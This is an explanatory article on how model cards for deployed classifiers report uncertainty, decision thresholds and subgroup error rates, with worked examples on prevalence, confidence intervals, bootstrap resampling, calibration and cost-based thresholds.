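# Reporting uncertainty, decision thresholds and subgroup accuracy for deployed classifiers

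## What a model card reports and why one accuracy figure is not enough

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to a category. Hospitals use classifiers to identify high-risk patients, police forces use them to search for faces, and websites use them to filter abusive comments. Often one organisation builds the model (the developer) and another uses it and is responsible for the resulting decisions (the deployer), so the deployer has to judge the model largely from its documentation. One common form is the model card, a short document that the developer publishes with the model and that describes its intended uses, test results and limits.

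Accuracy, the share of test cases that the model classifies correctly, is often the default way to summarize those results, as Google notes in its teaching material for developers. It is easy to understand and compare, but a useless model can also have very high accuracy because of how a classifier reaches its decisions.

### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers compute a score, usually between 0 and 1, and someone must choose a decision threshold, the score at or above which a case counts as positive. In the spam filter example in Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, one email scores 0.99 and another 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95. Changing the threshold therefore changes the errors users see, even though the model stays the same.

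Each decision has one of four outcomes when compared with the truth. A true positive (TP) is a spam email that lands in the spam folder, and a false positive (FP) is a legitimate email that lands there too. A false negative (FN) is a spam email that reaches the inbox, and a true negative (TN) is a legitimate email that reaches the inbox. The confusion matrix is the two-by-two table that counts these outcomes, and each of the usual error rates is one of those counts divided by a total.

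Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are truly positive, so the prevalence, or base rate, is 1%. A rule that flags no cases gets all 9,900 negatives right and is 99% accurate. A classifier that flags 90% of the positives and 5% of the negatives finds 90 positives and raises 495 false alarms. It gets 9,495 cases right, so its accuracy is 94.95%, about four percentage points lower than that of the rule that flags no cases.

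| Rate | Calculation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 9,495 / 10,000 = 94.95% |
| True positive rate (sensitivity, recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 10 / 100 = 10% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 495 / 9,900 = 5% |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 585 = 15.4% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 495 / 585 = 84.6% |
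| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | 10 / 9,415 = 0.1% |

The denominators are easy to mix up. The true positive rate is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags, while the positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. A developer can therefore truthfully advertise that this classifier catches 90% of positives, even though a deployer who acts on its flags will be wrong about more than five in six of the people flagged.

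### What prevalence does to the figures

Accuracy is a weighted average of the model's success on positives and its success on negatives, and prevalence sets the weights:

accuracy = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false positive rate)

At 1% prevalence, the true positive rate has a weight of only one hundredth in accuracy. If the classifier in the example missed all 100 positives and still raised the same 495 false alarms, its accuracy would fall only from 94.95% to 94.05%. This is why Google advises developers to avoid accuracy for imbalanced datasets, and to use it as a measure of performance only alongside other metrics.

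Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, it is 15.4% at 1% prevalence, 66.7% at 10% and 94.7% at 50%. Accuracy falls only from 94.95% to 92.5% over the same range. A developer who tests on a dataset that is half positives will therefore publish an accuracy figure that is about right for a population with 1% prevalence, but a positive predictive value that is far too high for it.

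Research on suicide prediction shows why one accuracy figure is not enough. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. For suicide, the pooled true positive rate was 45% and the false positive rate was 5%. With a one-year prevalence of 0.7%, that gives a positive predictive value of 6%. It also implies an accuracy of just under 95%, whereas flagging nobody would score 99.3%. Some of the studies looked much better because they compared people who had harmed themselves with a similar number who had not, which pushes the apparent prevalence towards 50%.

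Spittal and colleagues then calculated the positive predictive value, in different populations, of a hypothetical algorithm whose true positive rate was ten times its false positive rate. For suicide in the general population, where the yearly prevalence is 0.01%, the value was 0.1%. For repeated self-harm among people who had just been treated in hospital for self-harm, where the prevalence is 16%, it was 66%. They concluded that the existing algorithms were not accurate enough for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

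A classifier with a low positive predictive value can still be useful, depending on the follow-up. Checking 585 people to find 90 of the 100 positives might be worthwhile if the follow-up is a cheap second test, but it is hard to see how it could be if the follow-up is an arrest. Accuracy cannot show whether the classifier is suitable for either use, because it gives missed cases and false alarms the same weight.

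Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call a performance measure "proper" if a model with the correct probabilities gets the best expected value on it. They found that accuracy, like every other measure they reviewed that depends on sorting patients into high and low risk, is improper at clinically relevant thresholds other than 0.5 or the prevalence. Suppose a hospital refers every patient with a predicted risk of 10% or more. Accuracy is highest when the hospital refers only patients whose true risk is at least 50%. A model that understates risk, predicting 10% for patients whose true risk is 50%, would therefore have higher accuracy than a perfect model, but the hospital would fail to refer many patients it should.

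### The 2019 proposal

Before model cards, developers compared models mainly on metrics computed over a whole test set, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues sought to change this practice. They objected that systematic errors in face detection, criminal justice tools and comment filters had come to light only after release, when the people affected reported them. They wanted developers to look for such errors before release and publish what they found.

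"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a card of one to two pages with nine sections. The first two cover model details and intended use, including uses the developer considers out of scope. The third, on factors, lists the groups of people, the equipment and the environments across which performance might vary. The other six cover metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

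In the metrics section, the developer should state which performance measures the card uses, which decision thresholds it uses, if any, and the reasons for both choices. The developer should also state how they estimated the uncertainty in the results, for instance with confidence intervals. A confidence interval is a range computed from the test data by a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples. For digital cards, Mitchell and colleagues wanted a slider that would let the reader move the threshold and see the error rates change.

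For classifiers, "Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends listing four error rates (false positive, false negative, false discovery and false omission) and noting which ones the developer prioritised. Different people care about different rates. In the paper's surveillance example, the operators may want few false negatives, so that they miss nobody, while the people under surveillance may want few false positives.

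The quantitative analyses should then break these rates down by group, which is called disaggregated evaluation. The proposal calls for both unitary results, which cover one attribute, such as age or gender, and intersectional results, which cover groups defined by two or more, such as older women. Mitchell and colleagues explained the need for intersectional results with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which Emma DeGraffenreid argued that the company discriminated against Black women. The judges pointed out that General Motors hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But those women were white and those Black workers were men, so separate figures for women and for Black employees would have shown nothing wrong.

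### The smile detector and the toxicity classifier

Mitchell and colleagues wrote two example cards, and both are worth reading closely, partly because later research has exposed weaknesses in each.

The first card is for a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its intended uses include finding the smiling pictures in an album and describing images to blind people, and the card rules out using it to infer emotion. The test data came from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. Instead of accuracy, the card reports the four error rates by gender, age group and the two combined, with 95% confidence intervals from bootstrap resampling (drawing many random samples from the test data, with replacement, and recalculating the rates each time).

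The breakdown showed differences that an average would have hidden. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, and older men had a much higher false discovery rate than other groups, so many of the older men the model marked as smiling were not. A false discovery rate depends on prevalence, however. If older men smile less often in the photographs, theirs will be higher even when the model has the same false positive and false negative rates for every group. The card does not report how often each group smiles, so a reader cannot tell how much of the gap comes from differences in prevalence.

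The card reports a decision threshold of 0.5, chosen because all four error rates at that setting fall "within the same range (0.04 - 0.14)". This answers the prompt, but it is a weak reason, because the top of that range is more than three times the bottom and the explanation does not cover the consequences of each kind of error. Someone building an app to find happy moments in an album, for example, might accept many missed smiles to avoid showing a scowl.

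The test portion of CelebA has 19,962 images, according to *SEMASIA* (2026), but they show only about 1,000 people, by the count in *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018). That is about 20 images per person, and images of the same person are not independent tests. The card does not mention whether the resampling used to compute its intervals allowed for this.

An uncertainty interval also doesn't account for mistakes in the labels. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently label 1,000 of the photographs. The two labellers disagreed about "smiling" on 141 images and about "young" on 169. Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the collection, and CelebA's smile labels contradicted each other in 196 of those pairs. A model's error rates of between 4% and 14% are in the range where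 people disagree about what counts as a smile, so some of its "errors" are probably on images whose labels people would dispute.

Researchers can also look for bias without comparing groups. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by a team that included four of the same researchers, describes a test that alters one characteristic at a time in realistic generated faces. Several of these changes affected a smile classifier's predictions.

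The second card is for the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. This card has no threshold, and its only metric is the pinned AUC. The ordinary AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The pinned AUC is the same measure computed on a mixture of comments, half of them mentioning a particular identity group and half drawn from the whole test set. The card shows that version 1 of the model did poorly on comments containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual", and that version 5 did much better.

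Pinned AUC can suggest that bias has shrunk when the model has not changed. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) took version 1 and deleted half of the harmless test comments containing the word "gay". The pinned AUC for that word rose from 0.87 to 0.91. The metric is reliable on artificial test sentences with the same share of toxic comments for every group, but real comments rarely have that balance.

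The classifier's later history helps show how much a model card can do. Jigsaw published model cards and guidance on thresholds, which was unusually open for a commercial service. Even so, *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied the tool and found that researchers picked thresholds study by study and often did not report them. Jigsaw also retrained the model without a public log of changes. In one case the paper describes, rescoring a standard set of prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to rerun the old results.

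Mitchell and colleagues had warned that the value of a card "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself", and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading results, deliberate or not. They also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing. Their doubts about standardisation look sound so far, since *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) counted 947 different section names across the cards in its sample. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) observed that developers often leave out the disaggregated results, which take a lot of work to produce.

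### Three questions behind one number

If a card for the classifier in the worked example gives only its accuracy, 94.95%, a deployer still needs to know how uncertain the results are, what threshold the developer used, and which groups the results hold for. The accuracy figure comes from 10,000 cases and has a margin of error of about half a percentage point. But the true positive rate of 90% comes from only 100 cases, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 83% to 94%. At a higher threshold, the classifier might find 60 positive cases instead of 90 and raise 99 false alarms instead of 495. Its accuracy would rise to 98.6%, but it would miss 30 more people. The ten people it misses at the original threshold could also all belong to one group. If that group has 20 of the 100 positive cases, the classifier finds only half of them, but finds every positive case outside the group.

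## How precise the reported error rates are

A test set is a sample, so if the developer had collected a different 10,000 cases from the same source, every rate on the card would have been slightly different. Sampling uncertainty is the expected difference, due to this alone, between a rate measured on one test set and the rate the developer would find with unlimited cases of the same kind.

Many classifiers also attach a probability to each case, which readers can easily confuse with the uncertainty in the classifier's error rates. A score of 0.9 for an email is an estimate about that email, and whether such scores can be trusted depends on the classifier's calibration. An interval of 83% to 94% for the true positive rate describes uncertainty about the performance of the classifier as a whole. A larger test set narrows this interval but does not make the prediction about the email more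 certain. Much recent research on uncertainty in machine learning deals with single predictions, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026). A developer who advertises a model that "quantifies uncertainty" may therefore be telling a deployer nothing about its error rates.

### An interval for a simple rate

Accuracy and the error rates in a confusion matrix are all proportions. The textbook 95% confidence interval for a proportion, called the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate p. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of cases. The interval works when n is large and p is moderate, but classifiers tend to score near 0% or 100%, where it is unreliable. For 38 correct answers out of 40, it runs from 88.2% to 101.8%. For 40 out of 40, it shrinks to a single point at 100%, even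 though 40 cases are too few to show that a classifier never makes errors.

Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. The Wald interval uses the observed rate to work out how much noise to expect, which is a poor guide when the observed rate is itself a fluke. Wilson's interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error worked out from that possible true rate. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the two ends:

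(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, so z² is about 3.84. For 950 correct out of 1,000, the first part, p + z²/2n, is 0.9519, the part after the ± sign is 0.0136 and the divisor is 1.0038. The interval runs from 93.5% to 96.2%. For 38 out of 40, the same three quantities are 0.998, 0.083 and 1.096, and the interval runs from 83.5% to 98.6%. Both results could appear as "95%" on a model card, but the model tested on 40 cases might be wrong about one case in six.

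The n in the formula is the denominator of the rate in question, which can be far smaller than the test set. In the worked example with 10,000 cases and 1% prevalence, the intervals come out like this:

| Rate | Counts | Observed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9,495 / 10,000 | 94.95% | 94.5% to 95.4% |
| False positive rate | 495 / 9,900 | 5% | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| True positive rate | 90 / 100 | 90% | 82.6% to 94.5% |
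| Positive predictive value | 90 / 585 | 15.4% | 12.7% to 18.5% |

An interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many. André and colleagues found that classification studies typically need about 250 cases to get an interval ten percentage points wide, and about 1,000 to get one five points wide for balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates in each class). Figures for small groups of people are often imprecise because they are based on few cases.

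A test with no errors at all needs some care. If the true error rate is r, the chance of getting through n independent cases without a mistake is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest r that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean result solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the answer is about 3/n, and this is known as the rule of three. A classifier that makes no errors in 50 cases could still have a true error rate of nearly 6%. To support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 cases without a single mistake. (The rule gives a one-sided limit. The two-sided Wilson interval for 0 errors in 50 goes up to 7.1%.)

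André and colleagues tested these methods using 19 trained models on 12 medical image classification tasks. They fitted a smooth distribution to each model's outputs and treated it as the truth, so they knew the value each interval should contain. They then drew 10,000 artificial test sets of each of several sizes and measured coverage, the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value. With only ten cases, Wilson intervals for accuracy had a coverage close to 95%. The Wald interval did poorly, and Clopper–Pearson, another well-known method, gave wider intervals than necessary. Most of the bad failures came from imbalanced test sets, where one class had very few cases.

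People who test language models disagree about the Wald interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended standard errors based on the central limit theorem, which give the Wald interval when answers are marked right or wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied that such intervals are fine with thousands of questions but usually far too narrow with fewer than a few hundred. A benchmark in Miller's illustration is that small, with 164 questions. The dispute matters little for a simple proportion, because the Wilson interval is safer on small samples and takes only one more line of arithmetic.

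### The bootstrap

Some quantities on a model card have no such convenient formula, for instance the AUC or the ratio between two groups' error rates. For these, developers often use the bootstrap, as Mitchell and colleagues did for their smile detector. The simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, works as follows:

1. List all n test cases, each with its true label and the model's score.
2. Draw n cases from the list at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some cases will turn up two or three times, and about 37% will not turn up at all.
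3. Calculate the metric on the cases drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

The model stays fixed throughout. The test set stands in for the population it came from, and the spread of the results approximates how much the metric would vary across real test sets.

André and colleagues found the percentile bootstrap the most dependable version across the settings they tried, and it ran in seconds. With ten cases, its intervals covered the true accuracy only 91% of the time, but above about 25 cases the difference from Wilson hardly mattered. The default version in SciPy, a popular Python library, did well in many settings but failed badly for medians. All versions are limited because they can only reuse cases already in the test set. If a classifier gets 50 cases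 out of 50 right, every resample will also be perfect, and the bootstrap interval for the error rate will run from 0% to 0%, while the rule of three gives an upper limit of almost 6%.

### Several records from one person or hospital

All these methods assume that each case is an independent draw. Many test sets break this assumption because they contain several scans of each patient, thousands of records from one hospital, or many frames of the same face from a police trial. If a model misreads one photograph of a man, it will probably misread his other photographs too, so a twentieth photograph of him adds much less information than a photograph of someone new.

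Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases per person and ρ is the correlation between results for the same person, from 0 (no more alike than results for strangers) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases, and the interval should be wider by a factor of the square root of the design effect. The CelebA photographs used for the smile detector's card include about 20 of each person. Nobody has published ρ for that model, but if it were 0.2, the design effect would be 4.8. The 19,962 test images would then be equivalent to about 4,200 independent ones, and an interval that ignored the correlation would be less than half as wide as it should be.

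The developer can fix this in step 2 of the bootstrap by drawing people instead of images and including all the images of each person drawn. For averages, Miller gives a formula that makes the same correction. It adds a term to the ordinary squared standard error for every pair of cases in the same group, so the standard error grows when grouped cases tend to succeed or fail together. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error for one of Anthropic's models was three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which consists of the same mathematics questions in many languages, it was 1.9 times as large, and on a third test only 1.1 times. A developer has to measure the effect because it can't be worked out from the number of cases per group alone.

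Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested uncorrected 95% intervals by giving a small language model 100 mathematics problems at a time, generated from templates that vary the details of a question. The intervals contained the true score 99% of the time when the problems came from 100 templates, but 51% of the time when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. With ten templates, the score varied more than three times as much from draw to draw, even though the intervals were still about 13.5 percentage points wide. Because the correlation between variants was 0.74, those 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones.

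Resampling whole templates raised the coverage to 85%, a large improvement but still short of 95%. The method needs a fair number of groups. In a second experiment, Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from a few software repositories and resampled whole repositories. The coverage was 82% with four repositories and 53% with two. With one repository it was 0%, because resampling a single repository returns the same repository every time.

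A developer who has 10,000 records from one hospital is in the same position, because no calculation on those records can show how much hospitals differ. Qiu estimated ρ from earlier results on other problems and widened the ordinary interval accordingly, which brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. This worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. The developer could similarly use an older model's results from many hospitals to estimate how much hospitals differ.

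### How often researchers report intervals

Confidence intervals are easy to calculate, but few papers in medical imaging include them. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) examined all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining something in a scan, such as an organ or a tumour) from the 2023 edition of MICCAI, a leading conference in the field. Two researchers read each paper independently. Although 83.3% of the papers claimed to beat the state of the art, 54.8% gave no measure of variability and only one paper gave confidence intervals. The conference's own checklist includes error bars.

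The team then estimated the missing intervals for the 77 papers that gave enough information. The usual score in this field, the Dice coefficient, measures the overlap between the model's outline and the reference outline on a scale from 0 to 1. The best method's interval had a median width of 0.03, while its median lead over the runner-up was 0.01. In 64.9% of the papers, the runner-up's score lay inside the best method's interval.

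This last comparison somewhat overstates the uncertainty. Researchers normally run both methods on the same scans, and a difficult scan lowers both scores, so the difference between them varies less than either score. Miller therefore recommends analysing the differences case by case, and developers comparing a new version of a classifier with the old one should do the same.

The follow-up, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025), took this overlap into account. It added 126 classification papers from the same conference, for a total of 347 papers, and estimated the probability that each paper's winning method was no better than the runner-up. Among the classification papers, this probability was above 5% in 86% of them and above 30% in 58%. Among the segmentation papers, it was above 5% in 53% and above 30% in 25%. Only 13% of the classification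 papers and 10% of the segmentation papers had tested whether their differences were statistically significant.

The classification figures are less surprising given that the median test set had 500 images and the median gain in accuracy was one percentage point, or five images. Christodoulou and colleagues calculated that a gain that small needs a test set at least eight times larger. They did not have the papers' raw data, so they estimated from other datasets how often two models get the same cases right, but their conclusions held across a range of plausible values. A probability above 5% does not make a claim false, and some of these methods are probably real improvements, but readers cannot tell from the papers which ones.

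The US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report intervals when they seek approval for AI-enabled medical devices, according to André and colleagues, and Christodoulou and colleagues cite recommendations from the agency that date back to 2007. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft for comment of voluntary practices for automated testing of language models, with a section on analysing and reporting results, as it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, issued advice for outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It points them to power analysis, a calculation of how likely a test of a given size is to detect a difference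 that matters. Much of this advice also applies to classifiers, because their test results are also lists of right and wrong answers.

### What an ordinary interval leaves out

An ordinary confidence interval accounts for chance variation in which cases ended up in the test set. It does not widen if the labels are wrong, if the developer retrains the model, if the team has already used the same test set many times, or if the deployer's cases are unlike the developer's. Any of these can matter more than sampling variation.

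Wrong labels can bias a measured error rate. Suppose a classifier makes the wrong decision in 5% of cases, and the labels are wrong, independently, in 3%. The measured error rate will be 0.05 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.03, or 7.7%. With 100,000 test cases, the 95% interval runs from 7.5% to 7.9%, which is narrow but excludes the true rate of 5%. If the model has learned the labellers' mistakes, the measured rate can instead be too low. A developer can have a second person label a random sample of the test set, as Wu and colleagues did with CelebA. The developer can then publish how often the two sets of labels disagree and recalculate the error rates on the cases where they agree.

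A similar problem arises when a language model does the classifying or grading. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that standard intervals ignore the choice of prompt wording, of the model that judges the answers, and of temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. The intervals therefore contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level, and more data makes this worse because it narrows them without reducing the error from those choices. The developer can repeat the test with several reasonable wordings and judges and report the spread of results.

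The effect of retraining is harder to see in an average error rate. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 models with the same method, each on a different random subsample of COMPAS, a widely used dataset on reoffending. All 100 models predicted that one person in the test set would reoffend, but they split evenly on another. The second person's prediction would depend on which model the developer kept.

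Cooper and colleagues called their measure of this self-consistency, the chance that two models trained in the same way agree about a case. If B₀ of the B models classify the case as negative and B₁ as positive, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

If 101 models split 80 to 21 on a prediction, self-consistency is 0.67. An even split gives about 0.5, the lowest possible value. When the team trained 101 random forests (which combine many decision trees) on COMPAS, about half of the test cases had self-consistency below 0.7. Nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, so the predictions for those people were effectively arbitrary. Two models can each be wrong about 30% of people but not the same people, so error rates can fail to show this disagreement at all.

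The team also tried withholding a decision whenever self-consistency was below 0.75. On the Old Adult benchmark, single models had an error rate of 17%, while the new method had an error rate of 8% on the cases it decided. On the cases it set aside, the error rate would have been close to 40%. But on COMPAS, almost half of the cases fell below the cut-off, and someone would still have to decide about those people by other means. High self-consistency also doesn't prove accuracy, because all the models can make the same mistake.

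If a deployer uses one frozen model, the ordinary interval describes its error rates correctly, because the model gives the same answer every time. Variation between training runs still matters to a person whose prediction would have flipped under an equally good model, and it matters to the deployer once the developer retrains, as Jigsaw did with its toxicity classifier. To report this variation, a developer can train the model several times, publish the range of each error rate, and state what share of test cases received different predictions across runs. If that is too expensive for a very large model, the developer can at least state in the model card that the figures come from a single training run.

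Reusing the test set makes results look better than they are. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a classifier on the same 500 cases, and every version has a true accuracy of 90%, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 92.5% on average. The inflation would be smaller in practice because the versions make many of the same mistakes, but an interval calculated for the best version alone doesn't correct for choosing it from 20. Christodoulou and colleagues list this reuse among the main sources of unfounded claims. The cleanest solution is to set aside cases that nobody uses until the final version is ready. Failing that, the card can state how many versions the team compared on the test set. An outside body can also keep the test data secret. NIST has launched a programme that does this, initially for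 models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

The test set may also differ from the cases the classifier receives in use. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If a classifier always gives the same output for the same input, its benchmark accuracy has no uncertainty, because the developer can count the errors. The intervals in this section are for generalized accuracy. NIST compared 22 language models on three benchmarks and noted that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The developer should therefore describe the population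 that the interval is meant to cover, including the source and dates of the cases and how the team selected them.

### Whether intervals give false assurance

Even generalized accuracy only covers cases similar to those in the test, and the deployer's cases may be different. A serious objection to intervals is that they can leave out this difference. Suppose a classifier's accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of five percentage points. A developer who tests 1,000 cases at one hospital and gets 95% can report a margin of about 1.4 points either way, although accuracy at the next hospital could be ten points lower. Testing ten times as many cases at the first hospital would cut the margin to about 0.4 points and make the card look more certain, but it wouldn't reduce the variation between hospitals. A deployer who sees "95% confidence" on the card might reasonably think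 it refers to their own hospital.

This objection seems right for a large test at a single site, but it has less force for small tests, where sampling error is a large part of the problem. A result of 38 out of 40 is too imprecise to support much of a claim even about the hospital that supplied the cases, and Christodoulou and colleagues found that sampling error alone put most of the classification papers' claims in doubt. A deployer should assume at least as much uncertainty as the interval shows, and that is sometimes enough to reject a claim.

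Deployers also need intervals to find out whether performance has changed. Suppose a hospital tests the classifier on 200 of its own cases and gets 182 right, or 91%, against the developer's 950 out of 1,000. The 95% interval for this four-point drop runs from a gain of 0.2 points to a drop of 8.2, so the difference could just about be due to chance. If the hospital tested 800 cases and again got 91%, the interval would run from a drop of 1.6 points to one of 6.4, which would be good evidence that the classifier does worse there. The hospital can do this calculation only if the developer reports its number of cases or its interval.

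The developer can also show some of the variation between places in the published figures. If the test covered six hospitals, the card can list each hospital's error rate, with its own interval, next to the pooled rate. Qiu's results suggest that six hospitals are too few for resampling whole hospitals to give a dependable interval. But if accuracy ranged from 84% to 97% across the six, with reasonably narrow intervals, a seventh hospital would learn more from that range than from a pooled accuracy of 95% with a margin of error of half a percentage point.

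## Choosing and justifying the decision threshold

Each error rate on a model card applies to only one threshold, so even a precise true positive rate is of little use to a deployer who plans to use a different one. Choosing the threshold means deciding how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one miss. A short formula converts that number into a threshold, but it works only if scores match actual risks, so that a score of 0.1 means a 10% risk.

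### Whether scores match risks

A classifier is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20 of every 100 cases with a score of 0.2 are positive. Developers usually check this with a reliability diagram. They sort the test cases into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plot the share of positives in each bin against the bin's average score. The points for a well-calibrated model lie close to the diagonal. The model overstates risk where points fall below the diagonal and understates it where they fall above.

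The calibration intercept and slope, which come from a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on the model's predicted log-odds, measure two common faults. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, explain that the intercept should be 0 and that a negative value means the model overstates risk overall. The slope should be 1. A lower value means that the predictions are too extreme (too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones), often because the model has learned the noise in its training data. One model of coronary artery disease, developed at 18 European and American centres, had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. That intercept means that the odds of disease were, overall, about a third of what the model predicted.

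A model can have the right calibration intercept and slope and still be miscalibrated over part of its range. The 2019 paper therefore recommends a smooth calibration curve where there is enough data, and cites a suggested minimum of 200 positive and 200 negative cases. At 1% prevalence, getting 200 positive cases takes about 20,000 test cases.

Many developers publish a single figure instead, the expected calibration error. They group cases into bins by score, take the absolute gap between the average score and the share of positives in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Errors can cancel within a bin. In an example from *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024), half the cases in a bin score 0.35 and half score 0.65, while every case's true risk is 0.5. The calibration error is zero, although every score is wrong by 0.15. The result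 also depends heavily on the number of bins, as *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes.

A low calibration error doesn't show that a model is useful. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) points out that a model can achieve a very low calibration error by always predicting the observed frequency. At 1% prevalence, a model that gives everyone a score of 0.01 has no calibration error but cannot tell any two people apart. Calibration error is also an average, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy of scores near the threshold, which matter most. If the threshold is 0.1, a score of 0.8 that should have been 0.7 leads to the same decision.

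Calibration often fails when a model is used in a new place, because a model developed where a disease is common tends to overstate risk where it is rare. If only prevalence differs, the deployer can correct each score by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the new population's prevalence odds to those in the training data. Suppose half the training data were positives and the classifier gives a patient a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. In a population with 1% prevalence, the prevalence odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99 and the risk is 8.3%. A hospital that acts only on risks of 10% or more would not treat this patient as positive.

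### From costs to a threshold

Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Take a case whose probability of being positive is p. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when the first of these amounts is smaller, and the two are equal when p is

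t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is t = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. Only the ratio of the harms matters, so a hospital can decide how many needless investigations it would accept to catch one more patient, without having to value a missed illness in absolute terms. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes the threshold as the point at which treating and not treating a patient have the same expected utility.

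The formula also works in reverse, so a threshold of t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. The traditional 20% threshold for treating people at risk of heart disease implies that one miss is as bad as four false alarms. A threshold of 0.5, the default in much software, implies that the two errors are equally bad, which few developers would defend for a cancer test.

Correct decisions often have costs too. For example, a patient who needs treatment may still suffer side effects. C_FN should then be the extra cost of missing a positive case compared with catching it, and C_FP the extra cost of a false alarm compared with correctly leaving someone alone. If a miss costs 9, treating a true positive costs 3 and a false alarm costs 1, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 1/7, or about 0.14.

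### Thresholds set by staff numbers or by a cap

Many organisations start from their staff numbers instead. A welfare office that can investigate 200 claims a week may take the 200 with the highest scores. This needs only a good ranking, not calibrated scores, but the threshold then changes from week to week with the mix of claims. Comparing it with the cost-based threshold is still useful. If the 200th claim has a 3% chance of being fraudulent and the cost-based threshold is 10%, the office is investigating people it should leave alone. If it has a 30% chance, the office has a case for hiring more investigators.

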